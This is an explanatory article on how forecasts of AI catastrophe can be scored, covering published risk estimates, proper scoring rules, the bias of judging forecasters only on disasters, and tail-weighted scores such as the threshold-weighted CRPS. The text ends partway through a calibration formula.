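# Scoring AI Risk Forecasts on Extreme Outcomes

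## How forecasts are scored, and why AI catastrophe is a hard case

A forecast of AI catastrophe puts a probability on artificial intelligence (AI) causing death or damage on a scale far outside ordinary experience. Company executives, researchers and expert panels publish such forecasts, and AI models now produce them too. For subjects like elections, prices and rainfall there is a long-standing way to judge a forecaster: wait for the outcomes, compare them with the forecasts, and compute a score. It is much less obvious that a good score on elections is evidence of skill at forecasting extreme outcomes, meaning results far into the tail of the range that people think possible. (The tail is the part of a probability distribution that covers such results.)

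### What the published probabilities refer to

In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. In May and June 2026 a panel of experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, presents these forecasts side by side in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The paper restates Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction "within the next few decades".

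Amodei's own words were vaguer. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios explains it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave 25% for "really, really badly" and 75% for "really, really well". He defined neither outcome and gave no date. The two numbers add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling future, so he probably did not mean either as a precise category. An earlier remark, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes, put 10–25% on something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could mean extinction or something much less severe.

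The panel answered a much more precise question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's members as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the catastrophe question as whether AI will, within some five-year period, cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. The experts also gave forecasts for two rates of AI progress, and their median probability for 2050 is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

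The two events overlap but are not the same. Extinction by 2050 would count as the panel's event, so an expert who gives that event 2% cannot consistently give extinction by 2050 more than 2%. But if humanity permanently lost control of its future and few people died, the panel's event would not have occurred, while Amodei might well call the result really bad. Part of the gap between 25% and 2% therefore comes from the choice of event, and part from the missing deadline. The rest is disagreement, probably a lot of it, but its size cannot be calculated from the two numbers.

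Other published figures have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01%, from the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" variously means extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has put extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so no one can score his forecast if governments do regulate.

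Forecasts' deadlines also get changed when people repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030. Shendruk's main complaint is that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is partly fair, but a probability can be useful without a data set if the person giving it has a record of being right about comparable things. It is unclear whether anyone has such a record for catastrophe.

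Surveys at least put one wording to many people. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports; a mean so far above the median implies a minority with very high estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result on the ground that four different versions gave similar medians, 5% in three cases and 10% in the other. That answers a worry about one unlucky phrase, though not a worry about who chooses to respond. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a slightly altered version to their self-selected audience,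 the mean was 50.5% before the event began. (Put to 241 language models, the question drew an answer of 10%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).)

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least 10% likely to produce catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. That study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves at least one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The panel's 0.3% by 2030 is for 800 million deaths, a threshold far harder to reach than $100 billion in losses, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The panel's median was 62% by 2050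 for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

A forecast of a yes-or-no event is a probability p between 0 and 1. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a score, and here a lower score is better. The oldest rule in common use is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It equals (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

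Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but is free to report any p. The score the forecaster expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so an honest report gets the best expected score. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general condition. If the forecaster believes G, no other forecast F has a lower expected score under G than G itself. The rule is strictly proper if every other F has a higher expected score, as with the Brier score.

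Scoring by the plain distance between p and y, without squaring, fails the test. Someone who believes q = 0.1 expects a score of 0.18 from an honest report but a better score, 0.10, from reporting zero. Under this rule, anyone who thought a catastrophe less likely than not would get the best expected score by reporting no chance of it.

The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is also strictly proper. It is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not, so that only the probability given to the actual outcome counts. To see both rules at work, pretend that Amodei's 25% and the panel's 2% referred to the same event by 2050:

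| Forecast and rule | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, Brier | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 2%, Brier | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| 25%, logarithmic | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 2%, logarithmic | 3.91 | 0.02 |

(Logarithms are natural.) Whether or not the event happens, the same forecast scores better under both rules, but a single outcome is weak evidence about which probability was closer to the truth. The rules can also rank two wrong forecasts differently. The 25% forecast has a better expected score than the 2% forecast when the true chance is above 13.5% under the Brier rule, or above about 9.6% under the logarithmic rule. If the true chance were 12%, the 2% forecast would therefore have the better expected Brier score and the 25% forecast the better expected logarithmic score. Both rules are proper, so the true probability has a better expected score than either forecast, but properness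 doesn't determine which wrong forecast should rank higher. The rules differ most when a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, which results in a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

Much of what matters about AI harm is its size, such as the number of deaths or the dollars lost. A full forecast of a quantity like this is a probability distribution, which statisticians usually write as a function F(z), the probability that the quantity is z or less. The chance of exceeding a disastrous level z is then 1 − F(z).

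The logarithmic score carries over directly. With f the density of the distribution (how thickly it spreads probability around each value), the score is −log f(y), where y is now the observed value. The other standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The symbol 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the observed value y is at or below z and 0 if it is above. For any single threshold z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "will the quantity be z or less?" The CRPS adds up these scores over every threshold and has the same units as the quantity.

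Suppose two forecasters predict next year's damage from AI incidents. The cautious one spreads probability evenly from $0 to $10 billion, and the confident one spreads it evenly from $0 to $4 billion. Lower scores are better. If the damage is $2 billion, the confident forecaster does better under both rules, with a CRPS of 0.33 against 1.73 and a logarithmic score of 1.39 against 2.30. If the damage is $9 billion, the CRPS is 2.43 for the cautious forecaster and 6.33 for the confident one, but the confident forecaster's logarithmic score is infinite because that forecast gave the outcome no probability. Both rules are proper, but this is a large practical difference between them for anyone concerned with extreme outcomes.

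### Calibration, and why it is not enough

People who vouch for a forecaster often cite calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing almost nothing.

In a town where it rains on 30 of every 100 days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days, of which 18 are wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 are wet. The second is also perfectly calibrated, but is more useful because the forecasts distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is not. The second therefore has a better average Brier score, 0.12 compared with 0.21 for the first, since lower scores are better.

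Lerch and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for forecasts of a quantity. They simulated 10,000 values in which one third of the variance was predictable and the rest was noise. A forecaster who saw the predictable part had a mean squared error of 0.67. Another, who always issued the overall distribution of values, was equally well calibrated but had an error of 0.99. The two differed in sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. A proper scoring rule rewards sharpness and calibration together.

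*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that calibration can even penalize useful forecasting. If the second rain forecaster becomes a little overconfident and says 95% and 10% instead of 90% and 15%, they are now less well calibrated than the forecaster who always says 30%. Yet their average Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.12 to 0.1225.

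A forecaster who answers "almost certainly not" to every question about global disaster will look well calibrated as long as no disaster occurs, whether or not they understand AI.

### Rare, late and possibly unscorable

All of these tools need outcomes to score forecasts against. Weather forecasters get a new one every day. No AI-related event has yet come anywhere near the panel's threshold, and if the panel is roughly right, none should be expected soon. Rarity also means that a forecaster can understate a probability by a large factor with little effect on the score. By the algebra above, reporting 25% when the truth is 2% adds 0.053 to the expected Brier score, while reporting 0.3% adds only about 0.0003, although the second forecaster has understated the danger almost sevenfold. In an average over many questions, ordinary errors on elections and prices would hide a difference that small.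 Paleka and colleagues make the related criticism that Brier scores overemphasize questions with a high base rate, meaning events that happen often.

Scoring these forecasts also requires a long wait. The panel's 2050 question may not be resolved (its answer settled) until the end of that year, long after the decisions the forecast was supposed to inform. Hubinger's forecast comes due around 2036. Amodei's has no due date, so it can never be resolved as "no", however many years pass without a catastrophe.

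A forecast of extinction can be scored only if extinction does not happen, because otherwise no one is left to record the score. The panel's event, by contrast, could leave up to nine tenths of humanity alive, and survivors could in principle look up the forecasts and score them. If extinction does not happen, a forecaster who gave it probability p gets a Brier score of p². Reporting zero therefore gets the best score that anyone could record, whatever the forecaster believes.

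## The bias from judging forecasters only on disasters that happened

Extinction is unusual because any record that people live to read will favor forecasters who said it would not happen. With disasters that people survive, public judgment tends to be biased toward forecasters who predicted them. After a crash or a flood, journalists look for whoever saw it coming, and the forecasters who missed it have to explain themselves. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines of both kinds, including "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so" from the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath, and "Weather Service faulted for Sandy storm surge warnings". They use the term "forecaster's dilemma" for the problem that when people judge forecasts only on cases where an extreme outcome occurred, forecasters benefit from always predicting disaster.

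One of their examples is the earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009. Six days earlier, a government commission on major risks had met to discuss a series of small tremors in the area. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Appeal judges acquitted the scientists in 2014. Italy's supreme court confirmed the acquittals a year later but upheld the conviction of the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

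According to Eos, the prosecution alleged that the seven defendants had assessed the risk inadequately and falsely reassured residents, and so had contributed to 29 of the deaths. Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial for Manslaughter for Bad Quake Prediction* reports, despite its headline, that the prosecutor accepted that the commission could not have predicted the earthquake, though many people remember the trial as being about that failure. He instead attacked the risk assessment as "superficial and generic". A court could in principle judge the assessment fairly, using only what the commission knew when it met. But the earthquake determined which meeting went to trial. If the tremors had died away, probably no prosecutor would have examined the same advice, however careless it was.

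### A simulation in which exaggeration wins

The simulation that showed why calibration is not enough also included a third forecaster, the "extremist". The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part of each value (μ, which accounts for a third of the variance), and the "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts the overall average of 0. The extremist also knows μ but adds 2.5 to it every time. This is a gross exaggeration, because the values are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and only about one in 160 is above 2.5.

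Lerch and colleagues scored all three on every value, and then only on values above 1.64, which make up the top 5%:

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst on all cases but the best on the top 5%. (For the CRPS, each forecaster gives a full distribution centered on the single-number forecast.) The ranking by logarithmic score reverses in the same way. On all cases, the perfect forecaster scores 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, but on the top 5% the perfect forecaster scores 2.30 and the extremist 1.88.

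The perfect forecaster does badly on the top 5% because values that high are mostly luck. They average about 2.06, and only a third of that comes from μ. The perfect forecaster's forecasts therefore average about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low, while the extremist's average about 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high. A forecaster who ignored the evidence and always said 2.06 would have a squared error of about 0.14 on the top 5%, much lower than anyone's in the table, but about 5.3 on all cases.

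The bias grows as outcomes become less predictable. If noise makes up a share s of the variance, the perfect forecaster falls short by about 2.06 × s on the top 5%. When s is 0.1, the shortfall is only 0.2, and adding 2.5 would score far worse even on those cases. Under squared error, the extremist beats the perfect forecaster on them once s is above roughly 0.61, and the simulation's value of 0.67 is not far above that. Smaller exaggerations beat the perfect forecaster at lower values of s, and for any amount of noise, a small enough exaggeration will do so.

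When Lerch and colleagues varied the amount of noise, they also found that the top-5% scores ranked the forecasters correctly if the signal was strong. They suggest that the signal is weak in macroeconomics and seismology. No one knows how predictable AI catastrophe is, but published estimates differ so much that the signal is probably either weak or hard to interpret.

### Why weighting by outcome breaks a proper score

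Judging only the disasters is an extreme case of a more general mistake, which is to multiply each score by a weight that depends on what happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that the quantity has density g. Take any proper scoring rule S₀ and multiply it by a weight function w(y), where y is the outcome. The score that the forecaster expects from reporting F is

∫ w(y) S₀(F, y) g(y) dy = c ∫ S₀(F, y) h(y) dy,

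where c = ∫ w(z) g(z) dz and h(y) = w(y)g(y)/c.

Dividing by c makes h integrate to 1, so h is a probability density. The right-hand side is therefore c times the ordinary score that someone who believed h would expect from reporting F. Since S₀ is proper, that person would do best to report h. The two sides are equal, so the forecaster who believes g also does best to report h. This report is proportional to w(y)g(y), and it matches the honest one only if w is the same for every outcome that the forecaster thinks possible. Lerch and colleagues take this result from a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan.

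For a yes-or-no event the formula is simple. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, and the score counts a times if the event happens and b times if it does not, the best report is

aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

A forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a 2% chance, and knows the forecast will count 50 times as much if it happens as if it doesn't, gets the best expected score by reporting 50.5%. If forecasts count only when a catastrophe happens, the best report is 100%, whatever probability the forecaster believes.

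Leaving out the quiet cases gives the same ranking of forecasters as scoring those cases zero. The average is over fewer cases, but this multiplies every forecaster's average by the same factor.

This bias matters even when forecasters aren't gaming the score. Journalists usually choose the cases after the forecasts are on record, but the selection still favors whoever was exaggerating all along. An honest forecaster who sees who gets the praise may learn to exaggerate next time. It is reasonable to care more about disasters than about quiet years, and a score can reflect this while staying proper if it weights thresholds rather than outcomes, as the threshold-weighted CRPS does.

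### Grouping cases by forecast

Dividing cases into groups can be sound, but grouping them by outcome can make a good forecaster look bad. The calibrated rain forecaster described earlier says 90% on some days and 15% on the rest, and their record is excellent when the days are grouped by forecast. But on the 30 wet days alone (18 with a forecast of 90% and 12 with 15%), their average forecast was only 60%, which looks like a serious underestimate. Their Brier score on those days is 0.295. Somebody who says 100% every day gets a perfect 0 on the wet days, but scores 0.70 on all 100 days, compared with 0.12 for the calibrated forecaster.

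Grouping by forecast works because calibration gives a standard to check against, but no such standard exists for the forecasts that came before a given outcome. What a good forecaster should have said before a wet day depends on how predictable the rain was, and an evaluator who looks only at wet days cannot tell. In the simulation, grouping the cases by forecast makes the extremist's bias obvious, since the outcomes average 0.5 when the extremist says 3.

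When two forecasters are compared on the cases that matter most, they may be able to influence which cases those are. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a weather agency with two systems for forecasting hourly rainfall. System A is cheap and automated. The people who run system B see A's forecast before they issue their own, and they claim that B is better in heavy rain. The agency will shut B down unless its squared error on heavy-rain cases is significantly lower than A's, and it has to decide which cases count as heavy rain.

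If the comparison counts only the hours when at least 20 mm of rain fell, B's best strategy is to forecast the average rainfall it predicts for such hours, even when it gives heavy rain a low probability. Counting the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm avoids selecting on the outcome, but B can then add an hour to the comparison by forecasting exactly 20 mm. This helps B whenever, by its own estimate, 20 mm would score better than A's forecast. Also counting the hours when at least 20 mm fell makes B's strategy more complicated but doesn't remove the incentive to distort its forecasts.

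If the agency counts only the hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, B cannot game the comparison, but A can avoid it entirely by keeping all its forecasts just below 20 mm. Similarly, if an evaluator scored AI risk forecasters only on questions where they gave at least 10%, many would forecast 9% to avoid being scored. It is therefore safest to choose cases using information that is known before the outcome and that no competitor controls.

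### Evidence from economic forecasts

The same reversal occurs in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation, using quarterly data from 1985 to mid-2011. The simplest model predicts each variable from its own recent values and assumes constant volatility. A more flexible version, which lets the relationships and the volatility change over time, had the best average score for both variables under both the CRPS and the logarithmic score.

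They then kept only the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters, those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%. The flexible model no longer came first on anything. For growth in the current quarter, its logarithmic score had been 0.83 on all cases, compared with 1.04 for the simple model. On the extreme quarters, it was 2.02, compared with 1.63 for the simple model. All four models also seemed to forecast inflation in the extreme quarters better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, although the current-quarter forecasts used nine months' more data. Only about ten quarters were extreme for each variable, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

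Human forecasters show a similar pattern. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model and found evidence for it in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst who correctly called the largest number of unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall record. Denrell reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that this analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others.

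Denrell also gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, whose inflation forecast was the most accurate in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few who had predicted high inflation, and he credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict one, while people who overreact to a striking signal often do, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains. The simulation gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If any forecast above 1.64 counts as "calling" an extreme value, the perfect forecaster calls only about one in 40 of the values that turn out that high, while the extremist calls practically all of them. Even with ten perfect forecasters for every extremist, extremists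 would make about four in five of the correct calls. But the extremist makes this call 93% of the time, and about 95% of those calls are wrong.

Denrell concludes that successful bold predictions are no sign of competence. This is probably right for the kind of forecast he and Fang studied, a single number. An economist who thinks inflation will most likely stay low but has a 10% chance of soaring cannot express both beliefs in one number, so anyone who forecasts soaring inflation has to predict it outright. A forecaster who gives probabilities can express both. If someone gave an AI disaster an unusually high probability before it happened, the finding is therefore a poor reason to dismiss them, but a good reason to check what else they gave high probabilities to and how often those things happened. Denrell and Fang, much like Lerch and colleagues, recommend counting all the cases.

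### Scoring only where people survive

That remedy is not available for extinction. Cases where extinction happens have weight 0, so the formula gives a best report of zero for a forecaster who believes any probability of extinction below 100%.

If 1,000 civilizations each had a 2% chance of being wiped out by their own AI systems this century, about 980 would survive. In each surviving civilization, a forecaster who said 0% would get a Brier score of 0, and one who said 2% would get 0.0004. If the survivors pooled their records, they would find that the 0% forecast scored better in all 980 cases. An outside observer who could score all 1,000 civilizations would find an average of 0.0200 for the 0% forecast and 0.0196 for the 2% forecast, and would correctly prefer 2%. More data from survivors would not help them, because the missing cases are the ones where the 0% forecast scores worse.

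Disasters short of extinction can produce a milder form of this bias. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, and there is a 50% chance that anyone would still be scoring forecasts after it. Because the catastrophe would be scored only half the time, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 5.3%. If the chance that scoring continues is only 10%, the best report is 1.1%. The distortion would probably be small for an event that kills 10% of humanity, though that depends on whether the organization that keeps the scores is still running afterwards.

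The value of a reward can also act as a weight. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth gives people an incentive to answer no, because the prize for predicting the wealth would be worth much less to them if it arrived.

Sempere also describes a problem caused by luck in a small sample, though it resembles the extinction problem. If a pandemic or other large catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the first one takes 50 years to arrive on average. By then, he writes, forecasters who say 2% will have a poorer record than those who say roughly 0%. They do fall behind at first, because each year without a catastrophe adds 0.0004 to the total Brier score of someone who says 2% and nothing to that of someone who says zero. There is an even chance that at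 least the first 34 years will pass without a catastrophe.

But when the catastrophe comes, it adds 1 to the total of the forecaster who said zero and 0.9604 to the total of the one who said 2%. The difference of 0.0396 offsets the penalties that the second forecaster builds up over 99 quiet years. If the first catastrophe comes in year 50, the totals are 1 and 0.98, and the forecaster who said 2% is ahead. Sempere's claim is therefore true until the catastrophe happens, and false afterwards unless the wait was about a century or more. Under the logarithmic score, a single catastrophe puts the forecaster who said zero permanently behind.

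Until a catastrophe happens, the two problems look the same in the scores. After 20 years without any AI catastrophe, a forecaster who always said zero will be ahead on questions about both an AI-caused pandemic and extinction. Such a pandemic could still reverse the lead on the pandemic questions, but after an extinction no one would be left to update the scores.

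## Scores that emphasise the tail and stay honest

An evaluator can build extra weight for survivable disasters into the score itself, which avoids rewarding exaggeration. The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores over every threshold, and some thresholds can count more than others. This idea is as old as the CRPS. The software documentation page *Weighted scoring rules*, from scoringrules, quotes an early remark that an experimenter particularly interested in certain values might give them more weight.

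### Weighting the thresholds

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, developed the idea into a method for comparing forecasts. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) can be any non-negative function of the threshold z. The simplest choice is a cut-off at some high value r, with w(z) = 1 when z ≥ r and w(z) = 0 otherwise.

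The score is proper because an honest forecast gets the best expected Brier score at every threshold, so no dishonest forecast can have a better expected total when the scores are added up with fixed weights. The outcome y affects the Brier score at each threshold but not the threshold's weight.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of exactly 30 mm of rain tomorrow and a 90% chance of less than 20 mm. With a cut-off at 20 mm, only the thresholds between 20 and 30 mm contribute. If the forecaster reports a probability p of 30 mm, the score is 10(1 − p)² if the heavy rain comes and 10p² if it does not. The expected score, where lower is better, is 0.9 for the honest report of 10%, 1.0 for a report of zero, and 9.0 for a report of 100%, which is penalised heavily for false alarms.

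### Conditional and censored likelihood

The logarithmic score has no thresholds to weight, so it needs a different fix. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, show that scoring only the tail outcomes can reward the wrong forecast. They compare a normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails, after scaling both to a variance of 1. The t distribution has the higher density at every value below about −2.5. If only outcomes in that range count, the t distribution always scores better, even when the normal distribution produced the data.

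Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, propose two proper alternatives, the conditional likelihood score (CL) and the censored likelihood score (CSL). Let w(z) lie between 0 and 1, and let P = ∫ w(z) f(z) dz. With a sharp cut-off, P is the total probability that the forecast gives to the tail. The scores are

CL(F, y) = −w(y) log( f(y) / P )

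CSL(F, y) = −w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − P)

With a sharp cut-off, the conditional score is zero when the outcome falls outside the tail. When the outcome falls inside, the score is the logarithmic score for the forecast's distribution within the tail. Doubling the density throughout the tail doesn't change the score, because it also doubles P and the two cancel. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting the shape they believe the tail has.

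The censored score treats everything outside the tail as a single outcome, "not in the tail". It equals −log(1 − P) when that happens and −log f(y) otherwise. This is the logarithmic score for a less detailed forecast, so it is proper for the same reason as the original. (A weight between 0 and 1 works like the chance that someone records the exact value instead of "not in the tail".)

According to Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, the censored score equals the conditional score plus a logarithmic score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome lands in the tail. The conditional score alone does not depend on the probability a forecaster gives to the tail. Suppose one forecaster gives a flood a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, but they agree on how large a flood would be if it came. Their conditional scores will be identical however many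 floods occur, but their censored scores will be 0.01 and 0.69 on every day without a flood. Holzmann and Klar prove that any proper score has this defect when applied only to the distribution within the tail, and that adding any strictly proper score for the yes-or-no question removes it.

*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a vase that holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim will win a car if he draws the silver ball. He thinks the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam has the better expected logarithmic score (1.13 against Jim's 1.33, where lower is better), mostly because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim cares only about his chance of winning the car, and he is exactly right about that. If silver is the region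 of interest, Jim has the better expected censored score, 0.45 against Pam's 0.52. The conditional score is zero for both of them on every draw, because once the ball is known to be silver, any forecast gives silver a 100% chance.

De Punder and colleagues build a general recipe from this idea. The evaluator merges all outcomes outside the region of interest into one, in both the forecast and the observation, and then applies any strictly proper score. For a one-sided tail, the threshold-weighted CRPS already works this way. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) proves that it equals the ordinary CRPS after raising every value below the cut-off to the cut-off. For a region with two ends, such as 20 to 50 mm of rain, the threshold-weighted CRPS is still proper, but it depends on how the forecast splits the remaining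 probability between values below and above the region. The recipe provides scores that don't depend on this split.

The same idea extends to forecasts of when something will happen. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) treats all times after the end of the observation period as a single outcome. The score can then identify the right probabilities for times within the period and the right total for later times, but not how to divide that total among them.

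### The three simulated forecasters again

Lerch and colleagues applied these scores to the perfect, unconditional and extremist forecasters from their simulation. The sharp weight has its cut-off at 1.64. The smooth weight is the cumulative normal distribution with mean 1.64 and standard deviation 1, which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

| Forecaster | twCRPS, sharp | CL, sharp | CSL, sharp | twCRPS, smooth | CL, smooth | CSL, smooth |
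|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.018 | <0.001 | 0.164 | 0.053 | −0.043 | 0.298 |
| Unconditional | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.204 | 0.062 | −0.028 | 0.345 |
| Extremist | 0.575 | 0.093 | 2.205 | 0.673 | 0.379 | 1.625 |

All six versions rank the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. With the sharp weight, the extremist's threshold-weighted CRPS is about 30 times as high as either competitor's, mainly because of false alarms. Even when the predictable part of the value is exactly average, the extremist gives the value an 85% chance of exceeding 1.64, which happens only 5% of the time overall.

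The gap between the other two forecasters is only 0.001, or about 5%, whereas on the unweighted CRPS the perfect forecaster was ahead by about 19%. The unconditional forecaster always gives a 5% chance of exceeding 1.64, while the perfect forecaster gives about 2% when the signal is average and about 10% when it is one standard deviation above average. These differences are informative, but their squares are tiny. The censored score is more sensitive to the ratio between small probabilities, and on it the perfect forecaster is ahead by about 20%.

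The threshold-weighted CRPS also largely restores the original ranking in the US economic data. For current-quarter inflation, with all the weight above 0.98%, the flexible model scores better than the simple model (0.018 against 0.026), although the simple model had looked better when only the extreme quarters were evaluated. For current-quarter growth, with all the weight below 0.1%, the flexible model again scores better (0.052 against 0.062). It scores better in most of the comparisons, but the statistical evidence for the difference is generally weaker than under the ordinary CRPS.

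### Sharp cut-offs and smooth weights

With a sharp cut-off, two forecasts that agree above r get the same score however much they differ below it. This may be what the evaluator wants, but it makes the score depend heavily on the choice of r, and few people think outcomes just below r are unimportant. The smooth weight in the simulation gives every threshold some influence, with weights of 5% at 0, 50% at 1.64 and 98% at 3.64.

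Smooth weights can make forecasts easier to tell apart, but partly because they also count ordinary outcomes. In the simulation, switching from the sharp weight to the smooth one increases the gap in threshold-weighted CRPS between the perfect and unconditional forecasters from 0.001 to 0.009. Nearly all of this increase must come from thresholds below 1.64, since the smooth weight gives thresholds above 1.64 less weight than the sharp one does. The larger gap is therefore not better evidence of skill in the far tail.

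The effect of a sharp cut-off also depends on the score. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) point out in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* that the threshold-weighted CRPS changes gradually as the outcome crosses the cut-off. The censored likelihood score jumps there, for example from 0.05 to about 2.28 for the unconditional forecaster when the outcome rises from 1.63 to 1.65.

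Taggart uses a compromise for daily rainfall in Sydney. The weight w(z) is zero up to 35.8 mm, which the city exceeds about 12 times a year, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 42.2 mm, which it exceeds about six times a year. Scoring the same forecasts again with the weight 1 − w(z) gives a score for ordinary rain, and the two scores add up to the full CRPS. An evaluator who publishes both can show how much of a forecaster's advantage comes from the tail.

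### How severe, as well as how likely

Two forecasters who agree on the chance of a disaster can still disagree about how bad it would be. Suppose both give a 10% chance of more than 20 mm of rain, but one expects 30 mm in that case and the other 100 mm. If the day stays dry, their censored scores are equal, because the score then depends only on the total probability of the tail. Their threshold-weighted CRPS differs, at 0.1 for the forecaster who expected 30 mm and 0.8 for the other. Allen and colleagues consider this sensitivity to distance an advantage, and they recommend the threshold-weighted CRPS over a version of the CRPS that uses only the distribution within the tail.

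There is also a practical reason for their advice. Many forecasts are sets of simulated outcomes, and for a rare event the set may contain none above the cut-off. The forecast then has no distribution within the tail to evaluate, and according to *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) the score can be undefined. The threshold-weighted CRPS doesn't have this problem.

Allen and colleagues do use the distribution within the tail for a calibration check. For each outcome above the cut-off, they compute

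(F(y) − F(r)) / (1 − F(r)),

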